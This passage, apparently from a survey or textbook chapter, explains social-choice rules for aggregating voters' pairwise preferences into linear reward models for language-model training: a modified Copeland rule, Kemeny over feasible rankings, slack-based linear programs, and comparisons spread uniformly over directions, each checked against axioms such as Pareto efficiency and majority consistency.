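2. Take the alternative with the most majority wins. Check whether any weights rank it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If none do, try the alternative with the next most wins, and so on.
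3. Give first place to the first alternative that passes. Fill second place in the same way from the remaining alternatives, and continue to the last place.

Each check is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. It looks for weights that satisfy

u(a) − u(b) ≥ 1

for every pair that the check requires to be in the order a, b. The number 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying the weights by a constant widens all the gaps. With m alternatives, the rule solves at most m(m + 1)/2 programs.

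The seven-alternative example from the previous section illustrates the rule. Its alternatives are p₁, p₂, p₃, n₁, n₂, n₃ and z, which has the value 1/4 in each of three features. Three voters have weights (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). They agree only that z and the p's are better than the n's. In pairwise majority comparisons, z wins 6, p₁ wins 5, p₂ wins 4, p₃ wins 3, n₃ wins 2, n₂ wins 1 and n₁ wins 0.

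The rule tries z first, but no weights can rank it first. It then tries p₁, which passes. For second place it returns to z, which now passes. The remaining alternatives follow in order of their majority wins. Weights of (10, 2, 1) satisfy all the conditions and give these utilities:

| p₁ | z | p₂ | p₃ | n₃ | n₂ | n₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.25 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −10 |

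This is the first voter's ranking, although two of the three voters prefer z to p₁.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies four axioms.

- Pareto efficiency is built in. The voters' own rankings are feasible and respect every unanimous preference, so the rule always has something to return.
- Pairwise majority consistency holds because a majority ranking is also the Copeland ranking, and the rule returns the Copeland ranking whenever it is feasible.
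- Majority consistency holds because an alternative that most voters rank first has the most majority wins, and those voters' ballots show that it can come first.
- Winner monotonicity holds because raising the winner on a ballot can't give any other alternative more majority wins. It can create new unanimous preferences, but only in the winner's favour.

The rule violates separability. It also violates a weaker condition, consistency for rankings, which Ge and colleagues call separability. Their example has seven alternatives, positioned so that every ranking is feasible, which makes the rule the ordinary Copeland rule. Among five voters, a has 5 majority wins and b has 4. Here b beats a but loses narrowly to two others. Among three more voters, a beats everyone and b beats everyone except a. With the same tie-breaking, both groups get the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, g. When the groups merge,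 b beats every other alternative and takes first place.

The rule also does little to determine the size of rewards. In the example with c′, the linear program allows weights of (1, 102), which give a, b, c′ and c utilities of 104, 103, 1 and 0, and weights of (100, 300), which give them 500, 400, 1 and 0. Both produce the right ranking, but someone who trains a language model on these rewards needs a reason to prefer one set of gaps to another.

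The rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the majority results, so voters don't have to submit complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from a sample. Majorities are easier to estimate than unanimity, because a single dissenter outside the sample can break unanimity. If voters' rankings are not feasible, there may be no weights that respect every unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule can't fill even the first place in that case.

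*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compares the rule with a linear Bradley–Terry fit in a simulation. The simulation uses the six alternatives from the impossibility proof for loss-based rules (a, b and c, and their near-copies a′, b′ and c′). Of the simulated voters, 60% have weights of (1, 1) and 40% have weights of (−1, 0). All the voters prefer c′ to c. Rawat varied the number of comparisons per pair from 5 to 2,000 and ran each setting with 30 random seeds.

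As the data grew, the Bradley–Terry fit violated both axioms more often, and with 2,000 comparisons per pair it did so on every seed. The modified Copeland rule never violated Pareto efficiency, and it never violated pairwise majority consistency with 100 or more comparisons per pair. The Pareto result is less impressive than it looks, because the rule was almost certainly given the unanimous preference for c′ over c as a constraint. Unanimity could not be inferred from the answers, since only about 62% of them favour c′ with the noise in the simulation.

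Both methods rank a first. The minority's utility for a is −2, its lowest for any alternative, so the utility of the worse-off group is −2 under either method. Rawat concludes that the simulation confirms the difference in axioms but shows no gain from the top-ranked alternative.

### Kemeny over feasible rankings

The Kemeny rule also has a linear version, which returns the feasible ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Its loss is the number of contradictions, which isn't convex, so the theorem on convex losses doesn't apply. The linear version satisfies pairwise majority consistency and consistency for rankings, for the same reasons as the ordinary Kemeny rule.

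Pareto efficiency fails, because swapping two alternatives in a feasible ranking may produce an infeasible one. Ge and colleagues give an example with 20 alternatives, seven features and six voters. The features are chosen so that comparing two weights settles the order within a group of alternatives:

- Alternative 1 ranks above alternative 2 if θ₁ > θ₂.
- Six other groups have three alternatives each. Their orders depend on whether θ₂ > θ₃, θ₃ > θ₄, and so on up to θ₇ > θ₁.

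All six voters have θ₁ > θ₂. Each of the other six inequalities holds for five voters and fails for one. No weights satisfy all seven, since that would make θ₁ greater than itself.

If the ranking violates θ₁ > θ₂, it disagrees with six voters on one pair and with one voter on three pairs in each of the six groups, which makes 6 + 18 = 24 disagreements. If it violates one of the other inequalities instead, it disagrees with five voters on three pairs in that inequality's group and with one voter on three pairs in each of the other five groups, which makes 15 + 15 = 30. The rule therefore ranks alternative 2 above alternative 1, although every voter ranks alternative 1 first. This also violates majority consistency.

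We could restrict the rule to rankings that respect unanimous preferences, as in the modified Copeland rule. Alternative 1 then stays above 2, and the six voters' rankings tie with 30 contradictions each. Suppose the rule returns R, the ranking of the voter who has θ₂ < θ₃. In a second dataset, two voters submit R and a third accepts every inequality except θ₁ > θ₂. The rule returns R again, with 4 contradictions. Merging the datasets removes the restriction, because the third voter's dissent means that the preference for 1 over 2 is no longer unanimous. R now has 34 contradictions and the third voter's ranking has 32. The rule therefore puts 2 first, although it returned R for both datasets and eight of the nine voters rank 1 first.

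*Leximax plurality*, a cruder rule, keeps consistency for rankings. It fills the places from the top like the modified Copeland rule, but uses first-place votes instead of majority wins. Ge and colleagues prove that it also satisfies majority consistency and winner monotonicity. However, it ignores everything below first place on a ballot, so it can violate pairwise majority consistency. In the earlier example, where only one of five voters ranks the Condorcet winner first, it puts the Condorcet winner last.

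### Adding slack to each alternative

These rules all return feasible rankings, and sometimes no feasible ranking satisfies the axioms. One could add features until a suitable ranking becomes feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues instead keep the features and add a separate number s(x), called *slack*, to the utility of each alternative:

u(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + s(x).

They then choose the weights and slacks that

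minimise Σ |s(x)|,

subject to u(a) − u(b) ≥ η for every required pair and −1 ≤ θⱼ ≤ 1 for every weight.

This is a single linear program. The required pairs are the unanimous preferences and the majority results, and the margin η is a small positive number.

For example, let a, b and c have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and suppose the majority ranking is b, c, a, which is infeasible. The program sets the weight to η/2 and gives b a slack of 1.5η, so the utilities are 2η for b, η for c and 0 for a.

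If the majorities contain a cycle, no utilities can satisfy all of them. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore order the alternatives by their number of majority defeats, fewest first, and drop every majority result that goes against this order. They never drop a unanimous preference, because if everybody prefers a to b, then b loses to a and to everything that beats a, so b has more defeats. An alternative that beats all others has no defeats and keeps all its wins. The resulting utilities satisfy Pareto efficiency, pairwise majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency. Unlike the modified Copeland rule, this method doesn't require voters' rankings to be feasible.

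The total slack for m alternatives is never more than η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, because that is enough to space the alternatives η apart, centred on zero, with all the weights set to zero. Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half this amount by placing the alternatives so close together that the weights can hardly separate them. If η is at most 1/m², the total stays below a constant, but a smaller η makes all the slacks smaller without making the ranking any closer to a linear one.

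Zero slack shows that the weights can satisfy every requirement by themselves. Positive slack doesn't prove that they can't, because η may exceed the largest margin the bounded weights can achieve. The requirements are impossible for a linear model if and only if some combination of their feature differences, with non-negative multipliers that are not all zero, adds up to zero. In the example, b − c is −1 and c − a is 2, so 2(b − c) + (c − a) = 0.

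The main limitation is that slack belongs to particular alternatives. A new chatbot answer has features but no slack, so its score depends only on the weights, and the guarantees don't cover the weights alone. The weights that need the least slack can even be a poor choice. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and four alternatives, described by a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. From best to worst, the voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, the program's solution has a slightly negative weight and a total slack of 3.03. Without the slack, this weight reverses four of the voter's six pairwise preferences, whereas any positive weight would reverse only two.

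They therefore add a second term to the total slack, λ times the sum of

max(0, η − (θ₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + θ_d(a_d − b_d)))

over all required pairs. It penalises the weights for each margin they fail to reach without slack. In the example, λ = 30 gives a positive weight and raises the total slack to 4.95. Whatever λ is, the total slack is at most (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the greatest distance between the features of any required pair.

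As λ grows, this becomes a fit to majority results with a hinge loss and bounded weights. The required pairs depend only on which alternative the majority prefers in each pair, since every unanimous preference is also a majority preference. The rule is therefore majority-only, so the impossibility theorem of Ge and colleagues applies. On some datasets, the fitted weights will violate a unanimous preference that other weights would have respected.

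The two programs may still do much better than an ordinary fit. In synthetic data with 11 voters, 50 alternatives and 25 features, the program with the second term had the lowest violation rates, and the linear Bradley–Terry model did worse as voters disagreed more. On the deliberation data, the Bradley–Terry model reversed 17.51% of the required pairs, compared with 1.39% for the program with the second term and 1.59% for the program that only minimises slack. The difference between the two programs is small compared with the variation between samples, which is about one percentage point for each.

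These rates were measured on the same comparisons used to fit the weights. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs in a sample, some of the improvement may not carry over to statements on new topics. The rates also favour the new method because it penalises violated majorities, whereas Bradley–Terry is fitted to predict individual answers.

### Comparing in every direction equally often

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fit and change the comparisons. When voters have linear utilities, only the difference between two alternatives' feature vectors matters in comparing them. The direction of this difference determines which voters prefer which alternative, and its length determines how strongly the comparison can affect the fit.

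They extend Pareto efficiency to all directions, so that it also covers alternatives nobody has compared. If every voter prefers to move in some direction, the fitted utility must rise in that direction. They prove that this holds if every voter judges comparisons spread uniformly over all directions, the difference between the compared alternatives always has the same length, and at least two voters' weights point in different directions. The proof also requires the loss to be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at 0. By symmetry, for fitted weights of a given length, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between those weights and the voter's own. If the fitted utility did not rise in a direction that every voter prefers, turning the fitted weights towards that direction could bring them closer to every voter's weights, which would lower the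 total loss.

For Bradley–Terry, we can work out the direction of the fit. Let x be the difference vector of a comparison, pointing to the preferred alternative, and let t be the fitted utility gap along x. The comparison pulls the weights along x with strength 1 − F(t), where F is the logistic function. We split this strength into 1/2 and 1/2 − F(t).

Summed over the half of all directions that a voter prefers, the first part gives a pull along that voter's weights, equally strong for every voter. The second part contributes the same for x and −x, because both the direction and the sign of 1/2 − F(t) reverse. Its total is therefore the same for every voter, and by symmetry it pulls in the direction opposite to the fitted weights. The pulls balance only if the fitted weights point in the same direction as the sum of all voters' weights, after each voter's weights are scaled to length 1. If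 every voter prefers a direction, the fitted weights therefore give it a positive score.

In the example with c′, two voters have weights of (1, 4) and one has (−1, 0). The sum of the scaled weights is about (−0.51, 1.94), which ranks c′ above c, as every voter does. But it also ranks b above a, because a has more of the first feature and that feature's summed weight is negative, although two of the three voters prefer a. This agrees with Hollender and Kraiczy's general theorem that pairwise majority consistency fails under uniform data for every strictly convex loss of this kind.

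Equal lengths are easy to arrange by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. In the example, this alone puts c′ above c, with Bradley–Terry weights of about (−0.4, 2.0). It isn't enough in general, because repeating the other comparisons often enough would reverse the order again. Uniform directions alone aren't enough either. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto efficiency can fail in two dimensions if the lengths vary with direction in the shape of an ellipse. It still holds if the lengths vary randomly within a fixed limit, independently of direction and voter. Uniform directions are harder to arrange and may require giving some comparisons extra weight or collecting new ones.

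Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable here. Suppose a share p of voters have one set of weights and the rest have another. The axiom requires the rule to switch entirely from the second set to the first as p rises past one half, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit to uniform data moves gradually between them.
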